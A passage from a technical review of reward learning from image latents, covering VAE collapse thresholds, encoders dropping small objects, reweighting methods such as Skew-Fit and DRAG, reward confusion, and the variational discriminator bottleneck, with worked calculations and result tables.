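A deep encoder can keep an object that a linear one discards, because it isn't restricted to straight directions. In the earlier example, a white square of 4 × 4 pixels appears on a black 84 × 84 image in one of 441 positions that don't overlap. Its variance adds up to almost 16 but is spread over 440 directions with λ ≈ 0.036 each, so a linear VAE with σ² = β = 1 discards the square completely. A deep encoder can store the position in two numbers. Distinguishing 441 equally likely positions takes ln 441 ≈ 6.1 nats, while knowing the position lowers the squared error by almost 16 and thus the reconstruction loss by about 8 nats. Storing the position can therefore lower the total loss. A 3 × 3 square has 784 such positions, which take 6.7 nats to distinguish, but knowing the position lowers the reconstruction loss by only 4.5 nats, so even a deep VAE achieves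 a lower total loss by ignoring the square.

So a deep VAE still weighs pixel error against information, but the variance of each direction no longer determines the result. Lucas and colleagues measured what happens in practice. They trained deep VAEs with 200 latents on handwritten digits (MNIST) and with 500 latents on photographs of celebrities (CelebA). They counted a latent as collapsed if its KL divergence was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of the images:

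| Fixed σ² | MNIST, collapsed | MNIST, total KL | CelebA, collapsed | CelebA, total KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 29 nats | 81% | 56 nats |
| 1 | 27% | 125 nats | 3% | 213 nats |
| 0.1 | 3% | 369 nats | 33% | 484 nats |
| 0.01 | 0% | 696 nats | 0% | 1,624 nats |

On both datasets, the total KL divergence rises as the noise variance σ² falls, as the linear theory suggests. The share of collapsed latents follows the theory on MNIST but not on CelebA, where it rises from 3% to 33% when σ² falls from 1 to 0.1.

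The VAE can also learn σ² during training, which Lucas and colleagues consider necessary for a full set of latents. In the linear theory, the starting value of σ² shouldn't matter if it is learned. In their deep VAEs on MNIST, σ² ended between about 1.2 and 1.3 from every starting value, but the share of collapsed latents varied from 23% to 74%. Wang and Ziyin dispute that learning σ² cures collapse, showing that every latent still collapses on some datasets and that only a β below 1 rules this out.

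Wang and Ziyin also trained nonlinear VAEs with five latents on MNIST, with σ² fixed at 1. As they raised β, the latents collapsed roughly where the linear theory predicted. At about β = 5, all five had collapsed and the decoder produced the same image for every input. *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE* (2023) derives a threshold in β differently, by analysing when training stays at a collapsed solution after reaching it.

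### Small objects in video games

The first attempts to infer rewards from video games had this problem. In *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) trained autoencoders on frames from random play and used the latents as input to an adversarial reward model. With many standard autoencoders, the ball or paddle was often completely missing from the decoded image.

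Their new autoencoder uses the fact that simple video games have only a few colours. For each pixel, the decoder outputs the probabilities of several classes instead of a brightness. Each class has its own Gaussian, with a learned mean and variance, so one class might stand for the black background and another for the white ball. Leaving out the ball now adds far more to the loss than it does with squared error. If z contains no information about the 4 × 4 square above, the best decoder gives each pixel a 1 in 441 chance of being white. The 16 white pixels then add 16 × ln 441 ≈ 97 nats to the loss, and the black pixels add another 16. With squared error and σ² = 1, leaving out the square adds only 8 nats.

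In frames from the game Pong, the new design reconstructed the moving ball much more sharply than the ordinary autoencoder, which almost erased it in one frame. The two had similar mean squared error, so a low pixel error is poor evidence that an encoder has kept a small object.

To test the reward, Tucker and colleagues used eight recordings of an expert agent per game. Only the reward model received latents, and the policy saw the images themselves. The games were Catcher, where a paddle gains a point for each falling block it touches and loses one for each it misses, and the Atari racing game Enduro:

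| Game | Small training set, images | Large training set, images | Large training set, latents | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catcher | some points | close to expert | close to expert | near the maximum for the comparison |
| Enduro | 0 | some points | some points | over 400 |

Tucker and colleagues didn't show that keeping the ball in the latents improves the reward, because they never compared rewards based on the new autoencoder with rewards based on an ordinary one. In Catcher, the latents did not improve on raw images. In Enduro, the agents learned to accelerate and stay on the road but not to avoid other cars. The discriminator's larger training set made the biggest difference in both games. The latents did reduce overfitting: in Enduro, a discriminator trained on 1,024 encoded frames mistook new expert frames for the agent's less often than one trained on about 16,000 raw frames.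 The paper gives most of these results as learning curves.

An object that is missing from the decoded image may still be encoded in the latents. When Brown and colleagues decoded Bayesian REX's latents for Space Invaders, the player's ship was missing from the images. They think the encoder had probably kept it, because the encoder was also trained to predict the player's actions. Training a small network to predict the object's position from the latents would be a more direct check.

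### Do pretrained representations help at all?

If standard encoders drop what matters, pretraining them should help little. Chen, Toyer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation*, a study first released in 2021, tested five kinds of pretraining on ten tasks:

- a VAE
- predicting the next image from the current image and action
- predicting the action between two successive images
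- SimCLR, a contrastive method that trains the encoder to recognise two altered versions of the same image among other images
- temporal CPC, a contrastive method that matches an image with the one that follows it

After pretraining, they trained the whole network further with behaviour cloning. For comparison, they also ran behaviour cloning without pretraining, both with and without image augmentation, which randomly shifts, rotates or otherwise alters the training images. The average scores over at least five runs included:

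| Task | VAE pretraining | Augmentation, no pretraining | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, run | 458 | 690 | 617 |
| Arm, reach a target | 880 | 874 | 452 |
| Finger, spin an object | 751 | 730 | 940 |
| Fruitbot, test levels | 13.2 | 13.7 | 2.2 |
| Miner, test levels | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| MatchRegions | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.28 |

None of the five methods gave a large improvement over augmentation across most tasks. On the cheetah, VAE pretraining did worse than no pretraining. Augmentation had larger effects, though it sometimes hurt. In the spinning task, for example, the right action depends on the finger's angle, which rotating the image hides.

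When Chen and colleagues added the VAE loss during behaviour cloning instead of pretraining with it, the cheetah's score rose to 724. This joint training helped with all five methods on the cheetah and the arm, and it usually helped in the spinning task, but it didn't help consistently in the other games.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the encoders capture the most visually striking features, while the right action depends on fine details. A turn of a few degrees can change the best action from left to right but barely changes the image. SimCLR has no decoder, yet in the platform game CoinRun its encoder relied mainly on the background, because the shape of the background is enough to tell most frames apart, and obstacles and gold help less. In the spinning task, where the background hardly changes, SimCLR focused on the moving objects. Removing the decoder therefore changes which features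 the encoder favours, but it doesn't connect them to the task.

A reward function may need less detail than a policy. When Chen and colleagues plotted VAE latents from seven CoinRun recordings, moments with similar expected returns formed clusters, but moments with the same action did not. In CoinRun, it is easy to see when the agent is close to the coin at the end of the level. Their GAIL results don't support the idea, though. On the cheetah, VAE pretraining scored 375, compared with 449 for augmentation alone. This is only an indirect test, because a GAIL discriminator usually isn't a valid reward function by the end of training. The encoder was also trained further after pretraining, so the study doesn't measure how much a frozen encoder would lose.

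### Latents that predict the reward

If the reward itself helps to train the encoder, a small ball can survive. Wang and Ziyin's result also covers decoders whose target differs from the input, so the threshold can be recalculated for a decoder that predicts both the image and the reward. Suppose the ball's coordinate determines the reward linearly, the reward has a variance of 0.25, and its squared error counts k times as much as a pixel's. With σ² = β = 1, the encoder keeps the ball if

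0.5 + 0.25·k > 1

so k must be greater than 2. At k = 1 the reward is worth no more than one extra pixel, and the encoder still drops the ball.

Havens, Nagarajan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Latent State Spaces for Planning through Reward Prediction*, remove image reconstruction altogether. Their model works as follows:

1. An encoder maps the observation to a latent state.
2. A dynamics model predicts the following latents for a given sequence of actions.
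3. A reward network predicts the reward at each of these latents.
4. The squared errors of the predicted rewards train all three networks, with no other loss.

A planner then searches for the action sequence with the highest predicted total. Havens and colleagues prove that if the average squared error is at most ε² for every sequence of H steps, the chosen plan is at most 2ε√H worse than the best one. With their horizon of H = 12 and ε = 0.1, that difference is at most 0.69. But the guarantee requires accurate predictions on every sequence, including those missing from the training data.

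Their main test shows the agent several pendulums at once and rewards it for swinging up only one of them. The others move at random. The latent state always has three dimensions, just enough for the angle and speed of one pendulum in the format used. One model learned its latents by predicting rewards, and the other by predicting the whole state, with a separately trained reward predictor. Both used 20,000 steps of random data. The average returns over 100 episodes were:

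| Pendulums | Latents trained on reward | Latents trained on state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −138 | −138 |
| 2 | −164 | −452 |
| 5 | −166 | −858 |
| 10 | −156 | −913 |
| 15 | −185 | −922 |

The state model and the reward-trained model perform equally well with one pendulum. When a second is added, three dimensions are too few to represent the whole state, and nothing in the state model's training favours the pendulum that affects the reward. In a similar test with running cheetahs, only one of which produced a reward, the reward-trained model's return was almost the same with five cheetahs (501) as with one (503).

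These inputs were lists of angles, positions and speeds, not images. Havens and colleagues solved the pendulum task from pairs of greyscale 100 × 100 images, but only with a single pendulum. The experiments therefore show that reward prediction can filter out irrelevant numbers, but they don't show how well it finds a few relevant pixels.

For reward learning, the method is circular because it needs the true reward at every step, and someone who has that doesn't need to learn it. Human labels can replace the true reward, but there are usually far fewer of them. A learned reward model could label the remaining data, but if it ignores the ball, its labels won't depend on the ball, and training on them still won't teach the encoder to keep it. The resulting latents are also trained for only one reward. If the user later wants a different pendulum swung up, the encoder may have discarded that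 pendulum.

### REED: predicting dynamics inside the reward model

Predicting what happens next requires no rewards, so every step the agent takes can help to train the encoder. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, presented a method of this kind, REED, in 2023. It adds a prediction task to a reward model trained on comparisons:

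1. The agent acts, and the algorithm stores each state, action and next state.
2. One network encodes the state, another encodes the action, and a third combines the two into a joint latent.
3. A simple dynamics function predicts the latent of the next state from the joint latent. The prediction error trains the encoder on all stored steps.
4. The algorithm picks pairs of 50-step clips on which three copies of the reward model disagree most, and asks which clip is better.
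5. The reward model computes the reward from the joint latent with one linear layer and trains on the answers with the Bradley–Terry loss.

The policy trains on the new reward, and the process repeats.

REED has two versions. The distillation version makes the predicted latent point in the same direction as the true next latent. The contrastive version makes it possible to pick out the true next latent from a batch of others. Metcalf and colleagues added both to PEBBLE, an established method for learning from comparisons, and also tested MRN, which uses the policy's performance to improve the reward model. A program answered the comparisons using the true reward. In the table, 1 means as good as a policy trained on the true reward, averaged over the whole of training and over ten runs:

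| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive | MRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Walker, walk | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Quadruped, walk | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| Quadruped, walk | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah, run | 50 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Cheetah, run | 500 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
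| Press a button | 2,500 | 0.37 | collapsed | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 2,500 | 0.15 | collapsed | 0.21 | 0.22 |

With only 50 comparisons, REED helps a lot on the walker and the cheetah. According to the paper's summary, REED with 50 comparisons matches existing methods with 500, but in the table this holds only for the distillation version on the quadruped, and only against PEBBLE. REED's results on the quadruped are 0.65 and 0.31 of the true-reward performance in the table. The 83% reported for REED in the summary is MRN's result.

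The results in the table come from state vectors, but Metcalf and colleagues also tested images. On one walking or running task with images, contrastive REED reached 53% with 50 comparisons, while PEBBLE reached 36% with 500. On others, including the running cheetah, neither method learned a useful reward. Image augmentation, which worked so well in the imitation study, made almost no difference on the walker with 50 comparisons but helped considerably with 1,000.

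The distillation version fails on the button and sweeping tasks because successive states are so similar. An encoder that gives every state the same latent can predict the next latent perfectly. The contrastive version avoids this because it has to pick out the right latent, which is impossible if they are all identical. Metcalf and colleagues did not see this collapse to a single latent with images.

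REED avoids circularity because its prediction task uses neither rewards nor human answers. But the task doesn't favour features that matter to the reward. If the encoder leaves out the ball, the ball is also missing from the target latent, so the prediction can still be perfect. In the contrastive version, encoding the ball helps only if other features don't already identify the next state, and in CoinRun the background already identified it. The reward model still has to learn about the ball from the comparisons.

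### Learning features from human comparisons

People can also say which differences matter. Metcalf and colleagues describe SIRL, which asks people which behaviours are similar and trains the reward model to give similar behaviours similar latents. This requires feedback beyond the usual comparisons. The ranking loss in Bayesian REX has a related purpose, but it trains the encoder on the same comparisons used to learn the reward.

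Ran Tian, Xu and colleagues introduced Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL) in *What Matters to You?* (2023). RAPL uses people's preferences mainly to train the encoder. It adjusts a pretrained image encoder using people's comparisons of videos of behaviour, so that distances between latents reflect what they care about. The reward then measures how closely the robot's video matches a preferred one, using optimal transport to pair the frames of the two videos so that the total distance between their latents is as small as possible.

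Training on people's choices addresses a weakness of goal images. If those choices never depend on the clock on the wall, training can reduce the clock's effect on the latents and increase the cup's. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, a 2024 extension, used RAPL to adjust existing robot policies on three real manipulation tasks and reported that RAPL needed five times less human preference data.

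RAPL requires some of the human feedback that could otherwise be used to learn the reward directly, though it doesn't require the true reward. Its advantage is that people's comparisons of videos only have to reshape the latents, while the preferred video supplies the goal. The compared videos must still differ in the ways that matter for the task. If the ball is caught in every video, no comparison depends on catching it, so training on the comparisons doesn't make the encoder any more likely to represent the ball.

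## How does the training data shape the latents and the reward?

The encoder usually learns from a large set of unlabelled images, and the reward function from a much smaller set of demonstrations or human judgements. Either dataset can lack situations the agent will meet later, with different consequences for each.

Suppose a robot has to put sound cups on a shelf and cracked cups in a bin. If the encoder's training images contain hardly any cracked cups, the encoder may give a cracked cup and a sound one the same latent, and so the same reward. If the encoder's training images contain plenty of cracked cups but the labelled images contain none, the latents differ, but the reward for a cracked cup depends on how the reward function extrapolates. New labels can fix the second problem, but the first requires new images and further training of the encoder.

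Labeling a few hundred images as cracked or sound and training a small classifier on their latents can help show whether the problem is in the encoder or the reward function. If the classifier does no better than chance on new images, the problem is probably in the encoder. If it does well, the reward function needs more labels.

### How rare can an object be?

For a linear VAE, the variance threshold from the previous section answers this. The VAE keeps a direction only if its variance λ over the whole dataset exceeds βσ². Let a feature's coordinate x be 0 in images without the object, and let it have mean 0 and variance 40 in images with the object. If the object appears in a fraction p of the images, λ = 40·p. With a threshold of 1, this gives:

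| Images with the object | λ | Fraction of x in the decoded image |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 75% |
| 5% | 2 | 50% |
| 2.5% | 1 | 0% |
| 1% | 0.4 | 0% |

The object changes just as many pixels in the last row as in the first. Recording ten times as many images with the same policy doesn't help either, because p stays the same. With RIG's β = 5 and σ² = 1, the threshold is 5, so the object has to appear in more than 12.5% of the images.

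A deep VAE is also less likely to encode an object that appears rarely. When the 4 × 4 square from the previous section appears in every image, storing its position takes about 6.1 nats and saves about 8. If the square appears in only 10% of the images, the latents also have to record whether it is there. Storing both presence and position then takes at least 0.93 nats per image on average but saves only 0.80.

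### The exploration loop

When an agent collects its own images, its behaviour determines which objects are rare. RIG trains its VAE on images that the policy has collected and draws the policy's practice goals from the latents, so it can get stuck in a loop:

1. The policy rarely reaches some region, and the VAE gets few images of it.
2. The VAE encodes the region poorly, and hardly any latents decode to it.
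3. The practice goals almost never lie in the region, and the latent distance gives no useful reward for approaching it.
4. The policy stays where it was, and the next images show the region as rarely as before.

In *Skew-Fit*, Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019) observed that the goals RIG generated on its own simulated tasks nearly all looked alike. The ball was in the same place, the puck was often at its starting point and the door was always closed. In the ball-pickup task, many methods lifted the ball at almost the same rate throughout training.

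### Skew-Fit: giving rare images more weight

Pong and colleagues' method, also called Skew-Fit, changes which images the VAE trains on. Each round works as follows:

1. The policy pursues practice goals, and the algorithm stores the images it reaches.
2. The VAE estimates the probability q(x) of each stored image.
3. Each image receives the weight w(x) = q(x)^α, where α is negative, so improbable images get large weights.
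4. The algorithm draws a new training set in proportion to these weights and trains the VAE on it.

The next practice goals come from the new VAE or directly from the reweighted images. Suppose a door is closed in 99% of the images and open in 1%, and q matches these shares:

| α | Weight, door closed | Weight, door open | Share of open doors after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
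| −0.5 | 1.005 | 10 | 9% |
| −1 | 1.01 | 100 | 50% |

If the open door is the feature with variance 40 from above, resampling raises its λ from 0.4 to about 3.7 at α = −0.5 and to 20 at α = −1. The VAE then keeps the feature, even though the robot hasn't opened the door any more often.

Pong and colleagues prove that, with unlimited samples, repeating this process leads to a uniform distribution over all valid states. The proof requires, among other conditions, that the policy reach states at least as varied as its goals and that q tend to be higher for states the policy reaches more often. The values of q don't have to be exact, as long as α is close enough to 0.

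In a test with four connected rooms and an almost perfect policy, goals drawn evenly from past experience stayed mostly near the start. With Skew-Fit at α = −1, the goals spread over all four rooms. A real robot arm also learned to open a door from images. RIG alone began to open it only after five hours, while RIG with Skew-Fit sometimes succeeded after three hours and almost always after five and a half.

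### DRAG: smoother weights

Weights that depend on the probability of a single image can become extreme. If the linear VAE ignores x, an image with x² = 40 has a log-probability 20 nats lower than the same image with x = 0. At α = −1, its weight is e²⁰ (about 485 million) times as large, so that one image could fill nearly the whole resampled set. Pong and colleagues reduce this risk by fixing the variance of the encoder's posterior, which keeps the estimated probabilities from falling to zero.

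Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2025), in *Imagine Beyond!*, address the problem with a method called DRAG. It uses distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst case among data distributions close to the one it has. Let ℓ(x) = −log p(x) be the VAE's loss on an image and r(x) the image's weight. The weights should maximise

E[r(x)·ℓ(x) − T·r(x)·log r(x)], with E[r(x)] = 1

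while the VAE trains to minimise the weighted loss. The first term raises the weight of images that the VAE models badly. The second keeps the weights close to 1, more strongly for a higher temperature T. For a fixed VAE, the best weights are

r(x) ∝ exp(ℓ(x)/T) = p(x)^(−1/T)

This weighting is Skew-Fit with α = −1/T. A difference of 20 nats in log-density changes the weight by a factor of 485 million at T = 1, but by a factor of only 7.4 at T = 10.

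DRAG computes the weights with a second network f instead. In a batch of n images, image i gets the weight

r(xᵢ) = n·exp(f(xᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(f(xⱼ))

The network f trains on the same objective, but its learning rate is 500 times lower than the VAE's. It therefore tends to give similar images similar weights and changes those weights slowly.

Castanet and colleagues compared RIG, Skew-Fit and DRAG in four mazes and on a simulated robot arm that starts out boxed in by four walls. In the mazes, the agent is a red dot seen from above. It starts in a corner and needs at least 40 of its 50 steps to reach the farthest area. The measure is success coverage, the share of test goals, spread evenly over the environment, that the agent reaches. It uses true positions, so a distorted latent space can't inflate it. After 4 million steps and with six runs per environment:

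| Method | Success coverage |
|---|---|
| RIG | levelled off early, clearly below DRAG |
| RIG with the best of four rules for choosing goals | under 60% on average |
| Skew-Fit | often passed RIG's limit, but unstable and below DRAG |
| DRAG | 80% on average |

The paper shows the results for plain RIG and Skew-Fit only as curves. In one maze, RIG got stuck at the first U-turn. Its latents for the area beyond the turn were disordered, and further VAE training eventually hardly moved any latents.

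Two further tests help to explain DRAG's advantage. Estimating p(x) more accurately, with ten samples per image instead of one, improved neither Skew-Fit nor DRAG, so the smoothness of the weights probably matters more than their accuracy. Rules that pick unusual goals helped RIG but did not improve DRAG, which suggests that reweighting the VAE's training images already provides the same benefit. A rule that gently favours goals of medium difficulty did improve DRAG.

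In these environments, only a dot or an arm moves, so an improbable image shows it in a new position. With a real camera, glare or a flickering screen can also make an image improbable, and both methods would give that image more weight. Castanet and colleagues acknowledge that wider coverage also doesn't make equal latent distances correspond to equal progress.

### When the images are there but the transitions are missing

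An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't explore to fill gaps in the data. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built 23 datasets for two navigation tasks to measure how much different gaps matter. Their method, PLDM, trains an encoder and a latent dynamics model without a decoder. It searches for actions that minimise the summed distance between the predicted latents and the latent of a goal image, so it plans with a reward based on latent distance.

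In the first task, a dot has to move from one room to another through a door. The good dataset contains 3 million steps, and about 35% of its trajectories pass through the door. In a second dataset of the same size, every trajectory stays in one room. The table shows how often each method reached the goal, averaged over three runs:

| Method | How it works | Good data | No trajectory through the door |
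|---|---|---|---|
| PLDM | plans in latent space | 79.6% | 34.4% |
| HILP | learns latents whose distances match the number of steps | 100% | 100% |
| HIQL | learns a policy that sets itself subgoals | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| GCIQL | learns a policy for reaching goals | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| GCBC | copies actions that led to a goal | 86.0% | 8.4% |

The second dataset has images of both rooms, but no trajectory connects them. So an encoder can be trained on images of every relevant place while the method built on it still lacks the information it needs. Sobal and colleagues suggest that HILP's latent space lets it join separate trajectories, whereas for most other methods a goal in the other room is always unfamiliar. PLDM's success rate fell by more than half, so a learned dynamics model only partly makes up for missing transitions.

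The methods rank differently when the data has other gaps. With only a few thousand steps of data, PLDM succeeded in almost half of the trials, while HILP needed much more data. When the actions were completely random, the dot mostly stayed near its starting point. The two points farthest from each other in a trajectory were about 10 pixels apart on average, compared with 28 in the good data. HILP and PLDM performed best with such data. The policies trained to reach goals performed poorly, probably because their training rarely included distant goals.

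PLDM's clearest advantage appeared in mazes with new layouts. When the layout stayed fixed, every method succeeded in at least 97% of trials. After training on random movements in only five layouts, PLDM was the only method that worked in layouts very different from those five. HILP, which had been perfect without the door crossings, failed there. Latents that fit distances well in known mazes don't necessarily fit them in a new one.

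The same PLDM model also worked with a different reward without further training. Reversing the sign of the latent distance made the agent flee from a pursuer, and it escaped more effectively than HILP. But these tasks are simple, and the dot in the two-room images has its own channel, so the results don't show whether poor data would make the encoder fail to encode a small object among larger ones. Planning also took 13.4 seconds per episode, compared with 0.12 seconds for GCIQL.

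### Rewards for features that coincide with success

Even if the encoder keeps every relevant feature, the labelled data may not show which of them matters. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right, so agents can learn the goal of running right rather than getting the coin. A reward model can make the same kind of mistake, which the paper calls reward confusion. It is a form of causal confusion, in which a model relies on a feature that only correlates with the outcome.

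When two features always occur together in the labelled clips, the encoder can influence which one the reward favours. Suppose the encoder's images have a background with λ = 50 and a ball with λ = 1.25, and the threshold is again 1. Both features vary as much in the labelled clips as in these images, but always together, and only the ball matters to the person. The linear VAE keeps both features, but the variance of its latent means is 1 − 1/λ, which is 0.98 for the background and only 0.2 for the ball.

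Many reward models train with a penalty on the sum of squared weights. Among linear rewards that fit the labels equally well, this penalty favours the one in which each latent contributes in proportion to its variance. The background then contributes 0.98/(0.98 + 0.2) = 83% of the reward and the ball 17%. If the two later vary independently, a typical change in the background moves the reward almost five times as much as a typical change in the ball. A feature that the encoder barely preserves can thus have less influence on the reward than a more prominent one in the labelled data.

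*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem for rewards learned from comparisons. The researchers found that irrelevant features, errors in people's answers and states that show only part of the situation can make it worse. They also found that optimising such a reward moves the policy away from the situations in the training data, to ones where the predicted reward is high but the true reward is low.

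An encoder that leaves the ball out of the latent state gives the reward model such a partial view. Suppose the ball decides every comparison, and the clip with a certain background is the better one in 90% of them. If the latents keep only the background, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward is ln 9 ≈ 2.2 higher for that background. This reward predicts 90% of new comparisons from the same source correctly, so a standard accuracy check is unlikely to reveal the problem. Comparisons in which the ball and the background favour different clips would reveal it.

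### GIFT: applying a reward to new objects

Nobody can label every object in advance. A person who shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class may also want it to pack modelling clay, but a reward for packing paintbrushes doesn't cover clay. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, use a language model, GPT-4o, to make the connection:

1. The language model receives descriptions of preferred behaviour and of other behaviour in the same scenes. It states the intent that explains the difference, such as "pack art supplies".
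2. In a new scene, it decides which objects matter for this intent. It replaces each relevant object with a training object that plays the same role, so clay becomes a paintbrush, and marks all others as distractors.
3. The original reward function, which doesn't change, scores the rewritten scene.

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four tabletop tasks with more than 50 objects. They compared it with methods that matched objects by image features, by text features, or with the same language model but no stated intent. For each method, they measured how often the reward scored the preferred trajectory in a pair higher, counting ties as half. GIFT improved on the next best method by 7% on the two simpler tasks, placing a mug and sweeping up a spill, and by 20% on packing a backpack and filling a drawer. On a real robot arm, GIFT's reward correctly gave higher scores to packing the clay and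 to storing a phone as a valuable.

The comparison with image features matters most for rewards on latents. A broomstick and a toothbrush were closer to the paintbrush in those features than clay was, so a reward that generalises by visual similarity would have favoured packing the wrong objects. GIFT avoids this, but it works on written descriptions of objects rather than image latents, so something else has to recognise the objects first. If the language model infers the wrong intent, the mistake can affect every new object, and GIFT has no confidence measure for deciding when to ask the user.

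### RoboScape-R: comparing reward types in new scenes

Tang, Shang and colleagues (2025) base the reward in *RoboScape-R* on images, using two world models. One predicts the next camera image from the robot's action. The other generates an image of the finished task from the first camera image and a written instruction. The reward combines the visual similarity between the current image and this goal image with a bonus when the first model predicts that the task is done.

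They compared four types of reward on a successful attempt to pick up and place an object in a new scene:

| Reward | Source | In the new scene |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | the simulator's true state | worked well |
| World model | similarity to a generated goal image, plus the bonus | worked well |
| Embedding-based | a small network on the world model's latents | worked less well |
| Proxy-based | a separate network on the images | worked worst |

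The embedding-based reward, which applies a function f to latents, comes closest to the two-stage scheme. Here f was trained on rewards that a hand-written rule assigned in the training scenes. The comparison supports the view that f can fail in new scenes even when the underlying model was trained on a lot of data, but it shows reward curves for only one trajectory.

The success rates of trained policies cover more cases. Tang and colleagues trained OpenVLA, a large pretrained robot policy, either in a simulator with the rule-based reward or in the world model with its own reward:

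| Task | Familiar scenes, simulator | Familiar scenes, world model | New scenes, simulator | New scenes, world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 92.5% | 95.5% | 54.5% | 84.1% |
| Push | 97.7% | 98.4% | 93.0% | 97.5% |
| Pull | 89.1% | 91.4% | 39.6% | 85.8% |
| Move to a target | 92.5% | 94.6% | 41.5% | 82.1% |

Averaged with the results for a smaller policy, the gain in new scenes is 37.5 percentage points. The reward can't account for all of it, because the policy in the world model also trained in more environments than the one in the simulator. Much of the gain probably comes from this extra variety, since the rule-based reward itself worked well in the new scene.

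### Choosing the data and updating the encoder

Images from random actions are easy to collect for the encoder, but they rarely show the events that a reward depends on. Expert recordings show these events often, and adding a small share of them can be enough for the encoder to learn them. Suppose a cup is in the air in 0.1% of the random images and 50% of the expert images, and lifting it is the feature with variance 40. If 5% of the training images are expert images, 2.6% show a lifted cup. This is just above the threshold of 2.5%, so the linear VAE decodes only about 4% of the feature. With 20% expert images, 10% show a lifted cup and the VAE decodes 75% of the feature.

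Expert images alone would leave out failures. Kazantzidis and colleagues recorded deliberate mistakes for DROPJ. Such mistakes belong in both datasets so that the encoder learns to distinguish a broken cup from a whole one and the reward function learns to score it. Tang and colleagues generated imperfect behaviour automatically, using a motion planner to produce 500 efficient trajectories and 500 with detours or small errors in position and rotation for every task and scene. In the labelled data, it also helps to vary irrelevant features, such as the lighting or the colour of the shelf, independently of success.

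An encoder trained only on early data needs updating once the agent reaches new kinds of situations. In DRAG's experiments, the best schedule trained the VAE every 5,000 steps for the first 300,000 steps and every 10,000 steps after that. Castanet and colleagues tried three other schedules, including one with more frequent training at the start and one with less, and all gave worse results on average. The policy used a separate copy of the encoder that moved 5% of the way towards the new weights at each update. Without this smoothing, training was less stable, and at 1% the copy adapted too slowly.

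Each update can also invalidate the reward function. The VAE objective with a standard normal prior doesn't change if a latent and the decoder weights that use it both switch sign. An encoder retrained from scratch may therefore output −2 for an image that used to give +2, and a reward function that increases with this latent would then give the image a low reward instead of a high one. Further training of the same encoder usually causes smaller shifts, but these also add up. Storing the labelled images instead of their latents is therefore safer. After each update, the algorithm can encode the images again, refit the reward function and recompute the rewards of stored steps before the policy trains on them.

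## What does the prior over latents do to the learned reward?

Papers on reward learning use the word "prior" for three distributions. The prior over latents is the distribution that training pulls the latent states towards. A prior over rewards gives the probability of each reward function before any evidence is seen. For example, Bayesian REX restricts all weight vectors to length 1. A prior over judges describes how preferences vary between people, and the algorithm starts from it before seeing a given person's answers. Most of the evidence concerns the prior over latents.

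### How strongly the prior pulls

A linear VAE keeps a feature only if its variance λ exceeds βσ². With σ² = 1, a feature with λ = 4 survives at β = 1 and disappears at β = 5. Between these values it fades gradually, and the reward function has to compensate. Suppose the intended reward rises by 1 whenever the feature's coordinate x rises by 1. The encoder outputs a mean of x·√(λ − βσ²)/λ and adds noise with variance βσ²/λ, which gives these values:

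| β | Variance of the latent means | Variance of the encoder's noise | Weight the reward needs | Resulting noise in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.975 | 0.025 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | no weight works | – |

The last column is a standard deviation, and x itself has a standard deviation of 2, so at β = 3 the noise is larger than the differences the reward should measure. A reward function that takes the encoder's mean as input avoids the noise but still needs the larger weight, so a penalty on large weights favours more prominent features, as with the background and the ball.

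In the linear model, a weaker prior is always better for the reward, but deep networks need the noise to keep similar scenes close together in latent space. If the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01, the decoder has to work only in a tiny neighbourhood of each training image's latent, and the encoder can scatter similar scenes. For example, images of a cup 10, 11 and 12 cm from the edge of a table might have latents of 0.2, −3 and 1.5. A reward function fitted to labels for 10 and 12 cm could then give almost any value at 11 cm.

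There is little evidence on which value of β works best. RIG, which doesn't fit a reward function, worked with values from 1 to 10, and Deep RLSP used 0.001, but without images. Neither study ran a controlled test that changed only β, kept the images, labels and algorithm fixed, and measured the inferred reward.

### The variational discriminator bottleneck

The most direct evidence comes from a method that puts the prior inside the reward model. Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, keep the discriminator from becoming so certain that small improvements go unrewarded. Their method limits how much information about each observation reaches it:

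1. An encoder turns an observation into a Gaussian over latents, with 128 dimensions in the main experiments.
2. The discriminator D, a single linear layer followed by a sigmoid, classifies a random sample from this Gaussian as expert or agent.
3. The algorithm computes the KL divergence between the Gaussian and a standard normal prior, averaged over a batch that is half expert and half agent data.
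4. Encoder and discriminator train to classify correctly, with a penalty of β·(KL − I_c), where I_c is the information limit.
5. The algorithm updates the multiplier: β ← max(0, β + α·(KL − I_c)).
6. The agent receives the reward −log(1 − D(μ)), where μ is the encoder's mean.

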